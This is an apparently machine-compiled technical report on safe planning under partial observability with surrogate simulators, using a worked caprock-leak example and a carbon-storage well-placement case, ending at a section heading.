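# Planning safely with surrogate models when the state is only partly observable

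## Planning with a hidden state, and why planners use surrogate models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions in which the decision maker never sees the true state of the world, only noisy observations of it. Many high-stakes problems have this form. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system must choose whether to climb or descend based on imprecise readings of the other aircraft's position. An operator who pumps carbon dioxide underground for storage knows the rock only from a few wells and surveys.

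A planner is a program that chooses actions in such a problem, usually by simulating many possible futures and comparing the outcomes. The most accurate model available, the full simulator, is often too slow to run that many times, so engineers replace all or part of it with a faster surrogate. The planner then looks for a plan that earns a high reward and stays safe in the surrogate. Whether that plan also stays safe in the full simulator depends on what the surrogate replaces and what errors it makes.

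### States, beliefs and policies

A POMDP has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$ and a set of observations $o$. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The observation model $Z(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards.

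A simple example with invented numbers can show most of what can go wrong. An operator is deciding whether to inject carbon dioxide into a reservoir under a layer of caprock or walk away. The caprock is either sealed or leaky, and the operator's actions don't change which. The prior probability that it is leaky is 0.1. The operator can run one monitoring test before deciding. In the full model, the test raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if the caprock is leaky and 0.1 if it is sealed.

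Since the operator cannot see the state, it works with a belief $b$, the probability distribution over states given every action and observation so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition model. The factor $Z$ gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the result sum to 1. In the caprock example the state doesn't change, so only the reweighting matters. The probability that the reservoir is leaky and the test is quiet is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and the probability that it is sealed and the test is quiet is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. After a quiet test the leak probability is therefore $0.01/0.82$, or 1.22%. After an alarm it is $0.09/0.18$,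 or 50%.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations. Histories grow longer with each step, but the planner rarely needs them whole. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review the standard result that any POMDP reduces to a fully observed decision process whose states are beliefs, and that for finite horizons and a large class of discounted problems an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone. The value of a policy is the expected discounted reward it collects from a given belief:

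$$V^{\pi}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, b_0 = b\right]$$

The expectation averages over the hidden state, the transitions and the future observations, and it accounts for how the policy responds to those observations. So a test that yields no reward itself can still be worth running, because its result affects what the operator does next.

*A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (Corso, Zechner and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler approach, which drops the belief and plans on a best guess. The best-guess planner picked one reservoir shape that matched a single measurement, treated it as the truth and optimised the injection. Its injection plans caused leaks in five of ten randomly drawn reservoirs. A planner that kept a carefully updated belief caused none, although it used only 27% of the available storage on average, against 70%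 for the best-guess planner. Ten reservoirs is a small sample, but the difference in leaks is hard to attribute to chance.

### Failure probability and the chance constraint

Corso and colleagues included safety in the reward. Their planner gained reward for each unit of trapped gas and lost reward for each unit that escaped and for taking measurements. It also lost a fixed amount whenever any leak occurred. Most planners can handle such a penalty without modification, but choosing its size is difficult.

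Suppose in the caprock example that injecting into a sealed reservoir earns 1, a leak incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and walking away earns 0. With leak probability $p$, injecting is better than walking away when $(1-p) > \lambda p$, or $p < 1/(1+\lambda)$. An operator who wants a 1% ceiling on the leak probability must therefore set $\lambda = 99$. If the price of stored carbon then doubles, so that a sealed reservoir earns 2, the same penalty gives a ceiling of almost 2%, even though nobody has decided to accept more risk. Problems with many steps usually have no such formula, so designers try out penalties until the behaviour looks acceptable. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) had to sweep the penalty from 10 to 1,000 to trace how one planner traded reward against failures on a standard localisation task.

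The alternative is to state the limit directly. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of unsafe combinations of state and action. The failure probability of a policy is the probability that it enters this set at any time before the horizon, and a chance constraint requires that probability to stay at or below a limit $\Delta$:

$$F^{\pi}(b) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left[(s_t, a_t) \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \,\middle|\, b_0 = b\right] \le \Delta$$

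The planner then maximises value among the policies that satisfy the constraint. Regulators and engineers often think in these terms already; Moss and colleagues give the example of aviation, where target failure probabilities are common requirements. However, a chance constraint counts a trickle and a blowout as the same event unless the designer defines $\mathcal{F}$ more finely, and if the limit is strict enough, there may be no policy that satisfies it.

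The formula needs a starting belief, and the choice of belief can change whether a policy meets the limit. In the caprock example, suppose failure means injecting into a leaky reservoir, the limit is 1%, and the policy is "test, then inject if the test is quiet". Measured from the initial belief, this policy fails when the reservoir is leaky and the test misses it, which has probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, or exactly 1%, so the policy meets the limit. Measured from the belief after a quiet test, the failure probability of injecting is 1.22%, which exceeds the limit. The two figures are consistent, since a quiet test has probability 0.82 and $0.82 \times 1.22\%$ is 1%. The first is lower because it also counts the cases in which the test raises an alarm and the operator does not inject. Moss and colleagues state their constraint at the initial belief but also compute the same risk from later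 beliefs during search. In the caprock example, the 1% limit applies to the belief at the moment of injection, which is the stricter reading and probably the one an operator looking at a quiet test result would have in mind.

### How tree search spends its simulator calls

Computing the best policy for every belief is feasible only for small problems. Online planners instead find an action for the current belief only, carry it out, observe the result and plan again. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced a widely used online planner called POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning). POMCP builds a tree whose nodes are possible future histories. Its simulator can be a black box that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

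1. Draw a state at random from the current belief.
2. Choose an action. Where the tree already covers the history $h$, take the action $a$ that maximises $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$, where $V(ha)$ is the average return of that action so far and each $N$ counts visits. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.
3. Pass the state and action to the simulator, and move to the node for the action and the observation that comes back. Repeat from step 2.
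4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add one node for it and play on with a simple default policy, such as random actions, until the horizon or until the discount makes further rewards negligible.
5. Add up the discounted rewards and update the averages at every node on the path.

When time runs out, the planner executes the action with the best average return. It then moves to the branch of the tree that matches the real observation, and the simulated states stored there become its new belief. Silver and Veness call these states particles. Using particles, the planner doesn't have to compute the exact sum in Bayes' rule, which matters in a problem like Silver and Veness's partially observable version of Pac-Man, with about $10^{56}$ states.

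The caprock example shows why planning needs many simulations, especially when safety is at stake. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with the test, about 100 start from a leaky reservoir, and the test stays quiet in about 10 of these. The sealed reservoirs add about 810 quiet results, so the node "tested, quiet" collects about 820 particles, 10 of them leaky, which matches the earlier 1.22%. But an estimate based on ten leaky cases has a standard error of almost 0.4 percentage points, too large to distinguish 1.22% from a limit of 1%. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes nearly 15,000 simulations for just one action after one test result, and rarer failures and longer plans require more.

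Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second because their test problems were games and grid worlds with trivial dynamics. Corso and colleagues say that simulating a single transition of a realistic carbon storage model takes hours. At one hour per transition, the 15,000 simulations would take one machine about twenty months.

A simulator can be too slow for online planning even when each simulation takes only milliseconds. In *Multilevel Monte-Carlo for Solving POMDPs Online*, Hoerger, Kurniawati and Elfes (2019) used a physics engine to plan for a robot arm with four joints and 16 possible actions, allowing one second of planning per step. They considered the planner from *DESPOT* (2016), which searches over a fixed set of sampled scenarios and tries every action from each belief it expands. Expanding a single belief with 50 scenarios took about 14.4 seconds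 on average, because the planner had to simulate all 16 actions in each scenario, and each of those 800 simulations took roughly 18 milliseconds. POMCP needed around five minutes per step to converge to a near-optimal plan.

Hoerger and colleagues also found that POMCP and a similar planner could do better within the same time limit with a single coarse approximation of the dynamics than with the original. A faster model lets the planner search further ahead, which makes up for the model's errors up to a point. How much error the planner can tolerate varies from place to place, however. A coarse model was good enough while the arm moved in open space but too inaccurate among obstacles, where collisions happen.

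Silver and Veness prove that, for finite horizons and a correct belief, the search converges to the optimal value as the number of simulations grows. That value is optimal for the simulator the search uses. With a surrogate, the search therefore converges to the surrogate's best plan, and more computing time does not reduce the difference between the surrogate and the original model. A sampling planner also gives no certificate that its policy is correct after any finite number of simulations. For this reason, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) calls such planners unsuitable for safety-critical uses unless a separate verification step follows.

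### Where a surrogate can sit

Surrogates most often replace the transition model, since it is often the slow part. The replacement may be simplified physics, as when Corso and colleagues kept only buoyancy, so that injected gas fills the high points of the reservoir and spills from one to the next. It may also be the same physics with a larger time step, as in the robot arm example, or a neural network trained on runs of the full simulator. *Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety* (Wang, Corso and colleagues, 2023) uses such a network, which ran about a thousand times faster than the simulator. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (2022), He, Suau and colleagues run an exact simulation of only the part of the world that interacts directly with the agent, and learn a predictor for how the rest affects that part. They warn that replacing the original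 simulator altogether risks bad plans in situations that are hard to identify beforehand. A predictor trained on data from random behaviour could do poorly once a planner chose the actions, because those actions led to different situations.

Sometimes the observation model is the slow part to compute. For a robot with a camera, $Z$ has to give the probability of an entire image, and a neural network that does this well is slow. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) studies planners that use a faster observation model, such as a shallower network, while looking ahead, but keep the original for updating the belief on real observations.

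That separation matters more than it may seem to. Give the caprock example a surrogate observation model that is slightly too optimistic about the test, with an alarm probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9 for a leaky reservoir:

| | Full model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm probability if leaky | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Alarm probability if sealed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a quiet test | 0.82 | 0.811 |
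| Leak probability after a quiet test | 0.01/0.82 = 1.22% | 0.001/0.811 = 0.12% |
| Leak probability after an alarm | 50% | 52% |

The overall probability of an alarm differs by less than one percentage point between the two columns, so the flaw would have little effect on an error measure averaged over reservoirs. The leak probability after a quiet test differs by a factor of ten, because the chance of missing a leak is 0.01 in the surrogate and 0.1 in the full model. Injection therefore meets the 1% limit under the surrogate but not under the full model.

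The outcome depends on how the operator uses the surrogate. If the operator uses it both to plan and to update the belief, a quiet test leads to injection at ten times the risk the operator has computed. If the operator uses it only to look ahead, as Lev-Yehudi and colleagues do, the full model updates the belief from the real test result to 1.22%, and the operator decides not to inject. The operator then loses the price of the test. The test was not worth buying because no result could have allowed injection under the full model, but under the surrogate it appeared to have a four-in-five chance of allowing it.

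In large problems, the belief update is nearly always approximate. Corso and colleagues ran the same planner with two particle filters, a basic one and one that repeatedly adapts its samples to all the measurements so far. With the basic filter, the particles lost their variety, the belief became overconfident, and two of the ten reservoirs leaked. None leaked with the adaptive filter. Other researchers train neural networks to do the filtering. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the belief with a compact summary of recent observations and actions. An error in the belief update can affect later decisions as well as the current one, because the next update starts from the wrong belief.

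A surrogate can also replace step 4 of the search, which plays each simulation out to the end and takes many simulator calls. A trained network can estimate the remaining value at once. Moss and colleagues train one network that takes a belief and estimates its value, the promising actions and the probability of failure. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating* uses a learned estimate of the probability that an action triggers a violation within a fixed short horizon. That may be the right quantity for a robot near a wall, but a reservoir could leak decades after injection, so an accurate estimate could be low even when the long-term risk is high.

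Finally, the surrogate can be the entire environment in which a policy learns, so the full simulator is not needed once the training data exist. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues cite Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 work on these learned "world models" and note that the resulting policies have no performance guarantees. A related method plans at decision time inside a model learned from logged data. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) replaces the dynamics, reward, long-run value and safety constraint with learned models, and states that the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment". Younger also describes a hazard that affects every surrogate in this list to some degree. An optimiser searches for high reward and low risk, so it tends to choose inputs where the learned model wrongly predicts them, and with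 a fixed dataset no later experience corrects the error. In the caprock example, the surrogate's error about just one of the two reservoirs made injection look safe.

All these cases compare the surrogate with the full simulator, which is also a model. A proof that a plan's failure probability in the surrogate is close to that in the full simulator does not show how close either is to the failure probability in the ground. In the caprock example, the figure of 1.22% depends on an estimated prior and an estimated detection rate. If the real test misses two leaks in ten instead of one, the leak probability after a quiet result is 2.4%. If only one reservoir in twenty leaks instead of one in ten, it is 0.6%, and a planner using the full model would reject an injection that the limit allows. Only measurements from real reservoirs could show which estimates are right.

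## Choosing which part of the model to replace and how to build the surrogate

### Finding the slow part

A surrogate saves at most the time that the replaced part took. If the transition model accounts for 60% of the time per simulated step, even an instantaneous replacement makes planning only 2.5 times faster, because the other 40% remains. A builder should therefore start by timing each component while the planner runs.

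The slow part of the model differs from problem to problem. For the robot arm described earlier, it was the physics engine. In the camera problems that Lev-Yehudi and colleagues consider, it is the observation model, and even its simplified replacement takes far more computation than the transition model. In other problems, each step is quick to compute but the plan is long. Hoerger and colleagues also planned for a car-like robot whose motion follows a short formula but which needs about 200 steps to reach its goal. They approximated its motion with a longer time step, 0.4 seconds instead of 0.05, which reduces a route of 200 decisions to 25.

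The main designs differ in what they replace and in whether the full simulator must still run during planning:

| Design | Replaces | Full simulator during planning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on simulator runs | Transition model | Not needed | Errors build up over many steps |
| Simpler observation model | Observation model | Dynamics only | Wrong probabilities for rare observations |
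| Local simulator with a learned predictor | Distant parts of the world | Optional | Strong influence from outside |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | Most simulation runs | Needed for a small share of runs | Rare differences between models |
| Generative belief model | Belief update | Not needed for the belief | Depends on the mix of training cases |

### Replacing the transition or observation model

The most direct surrogate is a regression model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The builder runs the full simulator many times, stores the results and fits the model to them. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compared neural networks with XGBoost and Gaussian processes. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, while Gaussian processes are a classical statistical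 method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. On two simulated legged robots, the Gaussian processes failed completely. XGBoost predicted better than the neural networks, so a network is worth testing against simpler methods.

A model like this returns a single next state, and training it to minimise squared error makes it return the average of the possible outcomes. If a fault in the rock either opens under pressure or stays shut, the average is a half-open fault, which never occurs. Averaging does no harm when all the randomness lies in the hidden state. For example, a planner may draw a random map of the rock, but the flow through that map is deterministic. The Fourier neural operators that replace a carbon dioxide flow simulator later in this report fit this case. If the next state is random even when the full current state is known, the surrogate has to output a probability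 distribution. Errors also build up, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Cestero and colleagues warn that their models might produce pure noise after a few steps.

A surrogate observation model must also let the planner compute probability densities, because a particle filter weights each simulated state by the density of the real observation. A fast image generator that only produces samples is therefore not enough. In one experiment, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues replaced a mixture of 1,126 Gaussian distributions with a single Gaussian, which can both generate samples and give their density. This greatly reduced the planning time for the same number of simulations (500). They also prove a bound on the resulting loss of value, which a later section derives.

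### Simulating only the agent's surroundings

Some simulators spend most of their time on events that barely affect the agent. *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments* (He, Suau and Oliehoek, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which agents sit in a circle with one chair between each pair of neighbours. At every step, each agent reaches for the chair on its left or right and gets it only if the neighbour on that side has not reached for the same one. The planning agent observes only whether it got a chair, and that observation is wrong 20% of the time. With 129 agents, the full simulator computes 129 decisions per step, although only the two neighbours' decisions directly affect the planning agent.

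The local simulator keeps the exact rules for the agent's own two chairs and replaces everyone else with a network that predicts what the two neighbours will do. He and colleagues cite a proof that this loses nothing if the predicted probabilities are exactly right. The correct probabilities depend on everything that has happened near the agent so far, because the neighbours adapt to their own past results. The network is therefore recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary of its past inputs. At each simulated step, the local rules produce the next local state, observation and reward, and then the network updates its summary and draws the neighbours' next choices.

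With 1,000 simulations per decision, the planner earned about the same return on the local simulator as on the full one, in games with 5 to 129 agents. The local simulator's computing time hardly grew with the number of agents, while the full simulator's grew quickly. In the smallest games the local simulator was slower, because running its network took longer than simulating a few extra agents. Random guesses about the neighbours gave clearly worse returns than the trained network's predictions. The network's errors reduced returns more in a variant of the game where the neighbours' choices had a stronger effect on the agent's chances.

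He and colleagues then tried a traffic problem with nine intersections, in which the planner controlled the lights at the central one. The local simulator completed more than twice as many simulations in the same time. It led to much better results under tight time limits, though the advantage shrank as the limit increased.

This design suits problems where the rest of the world affects the agent through only a few variables. Pressure spreads through a whole reservoir, so a carbon storage model may have no small local part to keep. He and colleagues warn that in critical systems the predictor may fail on rare inputs, with catastrophic consequences.

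### A simulator that improves during planning

The self-improving simulator, which He and colleagues published two years later, drops the separate training phase. It starts with an untrained predictor and keeps the full simulator available. The planner is POMCP with three additions:

1. Before each simulation, the planner chooses either the full or the local simulator.
2. It updates the search tree with the result in both cases. If the result came from the full simulator, it also stores the run as training data and uses it to check the predictor.
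3. After each complete episode of the task, it trains the predictor on the stored data.

To choose, the planner needs to know how wrong the predictor is in the situations that the search is about to visit. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows when the predictor gives too little probability to things that happen. Each run of the full simulator reveals what the neighbours did, so the planner can look up the probability that the predictor gave to it. Over the $n$ remaining steps of the run, the estimated error is

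$$\hat{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\left[-\log \hat{I}(y_k \mid d_k) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_{k-1})\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is what the neighbours did at step $k$, $d_k$ is the history of local states and actions, and $\hat{I}$ is the predicted probability. The first term is large when the predictor gave the actual choice a low probability. The second term, the entropy, is the randomness that remains even when the full previous state and action are known. Subtracting it keeps that randomness from counting as prediction error.

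The formula should subtract the randomness that remains given only the local history, but nobody has an unbiased way to estimate that from samples. The substitute subtracts the randomness that remains given the full state, which is smaller, so the estimate overstates the error. For example, suppose the full state determines the neighbours' choices, but they look like a coin toss given the local history. The estimate then assigns even a perfect local predictor an error of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

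The planner compares this estimated error with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for the full simulator's extra computing time. A higher $\lambda$ allows more error in exchange for speed. An exploration bonus, like the one POMCP uses for actions, makes the planner return to whichever simulator it has used less. It has to keep checking because training on other situations can make the predictor worse in the current one, and the search keeps moving to new situations. For these reasons, He and colleagues could not bound the number of simulations the method needs.

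The first test used the chair game with 64 other agents and 100 simulations per decision. With moderate values of $\lambda$, the share of local simulations grew from episode to episode, and decisions became faster without a clear decline in returns. With $\lambda$ at 1.5 or 3, the planner relied on the untrained predictor from the start. Its early decisions were fast but poor, and because it seldom called the full simulator, it collected little data to improve the predictor. After about ten episodes, a planner with $\lambda = 1$ was roughly as fast as those with the higher values and earned much better returns.

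In a second test, the self-improving planner had 1/64 of a second per decision. At first it completed fewer simulations than a planner that used only the full simulator, because checking the predictor takes time. As the predictor improved, the self-improving planner overtook the other and reached higher returns than the full simulator alone could achieve within the time limit. With $\lambda = 2$ this took 20 episodes, even though the planner ran many simulations from the first episode.

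The method keeps the full simulator as a fallback, an advantage over a surrogate trained once and left alone. But it estimates error as an average, which hardly reflects a flaw like the caprock surrogate's tenfold error about missed leaks. The divergence between the true test model and the optimistic one is 0.14 for a leaky reservoir and 0 for a sealed one. Since one reservoir in ten is leaky, the average is 0.014. With $\lambda$ near 1, the planner would use the surrogate almost all the time.

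### Combining several levels of accuracy

Multilevel Monte Carlo takes most of its samples from a cheap model and uses a few expensive runs to correct the result. Let $X_l$ be the total reward of a simulated run at accuracy level $l$, from the coarsest level 0 to the full model at level $L$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_L] = \mathbb{E}[X_0] + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}[X_l - X_{l-1}]$$

The planner estimates the first term from many runs that each take little compute. To estimate each difference, it runs two neighbouring levels from the same starting state, with the same actions and random numbers. The two runs usually end similarly, so their difference varies little and a few pairs are enough to estimate its average.

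In the caprock example, suppose each simulated test of a leaky reservoir draws a random number between 0 and 1, and paired runs of the two models use the same number. The alarm sounds if the number is below 0.9 in the full model, or below 0.99 in the surrogate. For the policy "test, then inject if the test is quiet", the surrogate runs give a failure probability of 0.1%. The two models disagree only when the reservoir is leaky and the number falls between 0.9 and 0.99, which happens in 0.9% of pairs. Adding this correction gives 1%, the correct value for the full model. With only 100 pairs, however, there is a 40% chance that the models never disagree, which would leave the estimate at 0.1%.

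Hoerger and colleagues built this idea into a tree search similar to POMCP. For the robot arm, the levels differ in the physics engine's time step, from about 8 calculation steps per action at the coarsest to 1,000 at the finest. Each round of planning adds one run at the coarsest level and one pair of runs at a randomly chosen finer level, with each successive level half as likely to be chosen as the one before. In four robot tasks, the planner earned more reward than both POMCP and ABT, another tree-search planner. On the arm, ABT needed 15 seconds per decision to match the multilevel planner's performance at 2.5 seconds.

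Corrections based on few pairs are noisy, so the planner multiplies each one by a weight of $1/(1 + v/N)$, where $v$ is the variance of the differences and $N$ the number of pairs. This weighting can greatly shrink corrections for rare failures at first. If one pair in 100 differs by 1,000 points because of a collision that the coarser model missed, the weight is about 0.01, so the planner applies only about 1% of the correction. The weight approaches 1 only as more pairs come in.

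The other detail is that, at each point in the search tree, the finer levels only try actions that the coarsest level has already tried there, so they have no actions to try in a situation the coarsest model cannot produce. The convergence proof therefore assumes that every sequence of states and observations possible in the full model is also possible at every coarser level. Hoerger and colleagues call this assumption quite strong. Gaussian noise in the dynamics and the sensors satisfies it, but a flow model that rules out leaks would not.

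The planner also has to run the most accurate model while it plans, as Lev-Yehudi and colleagues point out. That is practical when a run takes milliseconds, but not when it takes hours.

### Generating beliefs with a network

Sometimes the belief update is the difficult step. In *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning*, Corso, Bigeard and Kochenderfer (2025) study a problem in which a mining company drills test holes before deciding whether to open a mine. The hidden state is a 32-by-32 map of ore concentrations, and each hole reveals the exact concentration at one point. A particle filter works badly here because almost no randomly drawn map matches an exact measurement. The filter has to accept approximate matches, and after several holes only a few maps keep any significant weight.

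Corso and colleagues instead trained networks to produce maps that fit the drilling results. The training data were 90,000 maps, each with a randomly chosen set of holes. The network receives one grid marking the hole locations and another holding the measured values. Each update uses the whole drilling record rather than the previous belief, so errors do not carry forward. The team tried generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce a map in one pass, and diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over hundreds of passes.

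| | Particle filter | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true map to the closest of 500 samples | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.02 |
| Average error in the mine's value | 13.4 | 20.0 | 12.2 |
| Correct decisions to mine or abandon | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Time relative to the particle filter | 1 | 0.06 | 15 |

These figures are for a filter with 100,000 particles and for the GAN and the diffusion model that came closest to the true maps. The GAN's maps were closer to the true maps than the particle filter's, but it was much worse at valuing the mine because it left artefacts between the drill holes. Anyone choosing by a general measure of realism would have picked the wrong model, and Corso and colleagues conclude that builders should judge a belief model by how well it supports the decision it is used for.

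The planning test used a simple planner that values a set of new drill holes by how much their results would improve the decision to mine. For each of 50 candidate sets, it simulated 50 possible results and updated the belief after each, for a total of 2,500 belief updates per decision. The average return was 7.0 with the better diffusion model and 2.5 with the better of two GANs. The particle filter, with 10,000 particles, averaged 3.4 or 6.1 depending on how close a match it required, so adjusting that setting gained nearly as much as switching to the diffusion model. These averages come from only 46 test maps, and the paper gives no error margins, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Drilling also does not change the ore, so the problem has no dynamics. A reservoir under injection would be harder to model.

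### Collecting the training data

A network trained on simulator runs is reliable only near the states in those runs. A builder can sample states evenly from the whole range of possible values, or run a policy in the simulator and record the states it visits. Cestero and colleagues compared the two approaches on four standard control tasks, using 100,000 training transitions per dataset. For the second approach, they recorded a random policy, an expert policy trained to do the task well, and an exploratory policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. They tested every surrogate on data from every collection method and scored it with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

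On the two tasks with only two and four state variables, evenly spread samples worked best. On the legged robots they failed, with average scores far below zero, because most combinations of joint positions and speeds never occur in practice. The table shows average scores for the surrogates trained on recorded policies:

| Training data | Ant (four legs) | HalfCheetah (two legs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.45 | 0.42 |
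| Expert policy | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Random and expert | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Exploratory policy | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Adding exploratory data to random data improved predictions, but adding expert data did not. Part of the improvement came from testing on some data from the same exploratory policy. A score of 0.57 is still low for a model that has to predict many steps ahead. The tasks were deterministic and fully observed, and Cestero and colleagues measured the quality of predictions, not the quality of plans.

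He and colleagues measured how the choice of training data affects planning in the traffic problem. They trained one set of predictors on data from a random policy and another on data that the self-improving simulator had gathered while planning. Planning with the second set gave better control with far less data. As the first set trained, its error fell on the random-policy data but rose on the situations that a planner reached. A reasonable procedure is therefore to train first on a mix of data that includes exploratory runs, plan on the resulting surrogate, run the full simulator from the states that the planner visits, and retrain.

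The builder also needs to sample rare failures deliberately. In the caprock example, a network trained on 1,000 simulated reservoirs would have to learn the miss rate, on which the decision depends, from about ten missed leaks. The builder can simulate more leaky reservoirs. The extra cases make an observation model more accurate, since it learns the probability of an alarm for a given state. But they bias a generative belief model, which learns the probability of a leak for a given test result, because that probability depends on how common leaks are in the training data. If half of the training reservoirs leak, the model learns a leak probability of 10% after a quiet test instead of 1.22%. The builder would have to correct for the changed proportions, for example by giving the extra cases less weight in training.

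### Using the surrogate for lookahead only, or also for the belief

POMCP takes its next belief from its search tree, so a surrogate used in the search also enters the belief update, perhaps without the builder intending it. Jinke He and colleagues did this in both of their papers. In their 2020 traffic experiment, the planner sometimes ran out of particles because no simulated state matched the real observation, and it then acted at random. The faster simulator delayed this by producing more particles. Some of its advantage may have come from the longer-lasting belief rather than from better lookahead, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Hoerger and colleagues avoided the problem by updating the belief with a separate particle filter.

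When a surrogate is used to update the belief, its error can grow with every observation. Suppose the caprock operator runs two tests whose errors are independent, and both tests are quiet. The leak probability is 0.14% under the full model and 0.0014% under the surrogate. The surrogate's estimate is too low by a factor of ten after one test and a hundred after two. Using the surrogate only to look ahead prevents this build-up, but the next action can still be unsafe because the search still uses the surrogate to estimate future risks.

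Updating the belief with the full model is often feasible even when planning with it is not. With a belief of 1,000 particles and a search of 100,000 simulations of ten steps each, the update requires 1,000 transitions and the search requires a million. If each transition takes an hour and 100 machines run in parallel, the update takes ten hours and the search takes more than a year. An operator who revises the injection plan once a year can wait ten hours for the update. A robot that decides every second may have to use a surrogate for both the update and the search.

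The builder also has to make the two models compatible. A local simulator omits most of the state, so the full simulator cannot start from its particles. To start the local simulator from a full state, the planner can extract the local variables, but the recurrent predictor also needs the local history that led to that state. Each particle in the full belief must therefore store that history.

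## A worked case: placing carbon storage wells with a neural flow model

Wang and colleagues combine several of these choices in one system. A trained network replaces the transition model, a tree search uses the network to plan, and a separate procedure updates the belief. They also publish enough detail to compare the surrogate's errors with the leakage the plans must prevent.

### The storage problem

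The site is a simulated saline aquifer, a layer of porous rock filled with salt water. A grid divides it into 51,200 blocks, 80 by 80 horizontally and 8 vertically. The hidden part of the state is the porosity map, which gives the fraction of open space in each block. A fixed formula converts porosity into permeability, which controls how easily fluids flow, so the belief only has to cover porosity maps.

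The planner first chooses a location for a monitoring well. It then places three injection wells, one each in years 1, 11 and 21. Injection stops after 30 years, but the simulation runs for another 500 because the gas keeps rising and spreading. Each well measures the porosity at its location. The monitoring well also records the gas saturation there (the share of the open space that carbon dioxide fills) over time. All measurements are noisy.

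The reward depends on where the gas ends up. Trapped gas can no longer move, free gas is still in the aquifer but mobile, and escaped gas has left it. With $\Delta m$ for the change in each mass during a step, the reward is

$$R = 10\,\Delta m_{\text{trapped}} - \Delta m_{\text{free}} - 1000\,\Delta m_{\text{escaped}}$$

One escaped megatonne therefore cancels the reward for 100 trapped megatonnes.

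### The surrogate

The full simulator is MRST, an open toolbox for reservoir simulation, and each run takes minutes to hours. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a Fourier neural operator that predicts the gas saturation in every block over time, and a convolutional network that then converts the saturation maps into masses of trapped, free and escaped gas.

A Fourier neural operator learns to turn one field, such as a porosity map, into another, such as a saturation map. Chandra, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Neural Operator based surrogates for CO2 storage in realistic geologies*, describe its main building block, which computes

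$$z_{l+1} = \sigma\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R_l \cdot \mathcal{F}(z_l)\big) + W_l z_l\right)$$

Here $z_l$ is the field after layer $l$, with several numbers at each grid point. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites the field as a sum of waves. The layer keeps only the longest waves, multiplies them by trained weights $R_l$ and transforms the result back. Since each wave spans the whole grid, a single layer can carry the effect of an injector to the far side of the aquifer. The term $W_l z_l$ works on each grid point separately and helps preserve fine detail that the long waves miss. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

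Wang and colleagues used four such layers and treated time as a fourth dimension, so the network predicts all 30 years of injection in one pass. Errors in one year's prediction therefore don't feed into the next, as they would in a surrogate that advances step by step. A second operator predicts the 500 years after injection. It takes the saturation map from the injection period as an input, so errors in that map can carry over into its predictions.

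The convolutional network has a separate output for each of the three masses, and nothing in the published design forces these outputs to add up to the mass injected. This is a weakness when escaped gas is a small part of the total, because an error in the overall balance can be as large as the leak. Chandra and colleagues found that their own operator, trained without any constraint on total mass, had its largest errors in mass conservation, including several outliers. Penalizing these errors during training reduced them, but too large a penalty made other predictions worse.

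Wang and colleagues trained the saturation networks on 300 simulator runs and the mass networks on 600. The surrogate's thousandfold speed-up does not include the computing time for these runs. This omission matters because the search itself uses few simulations.

### Planning with 100 simulations per decision

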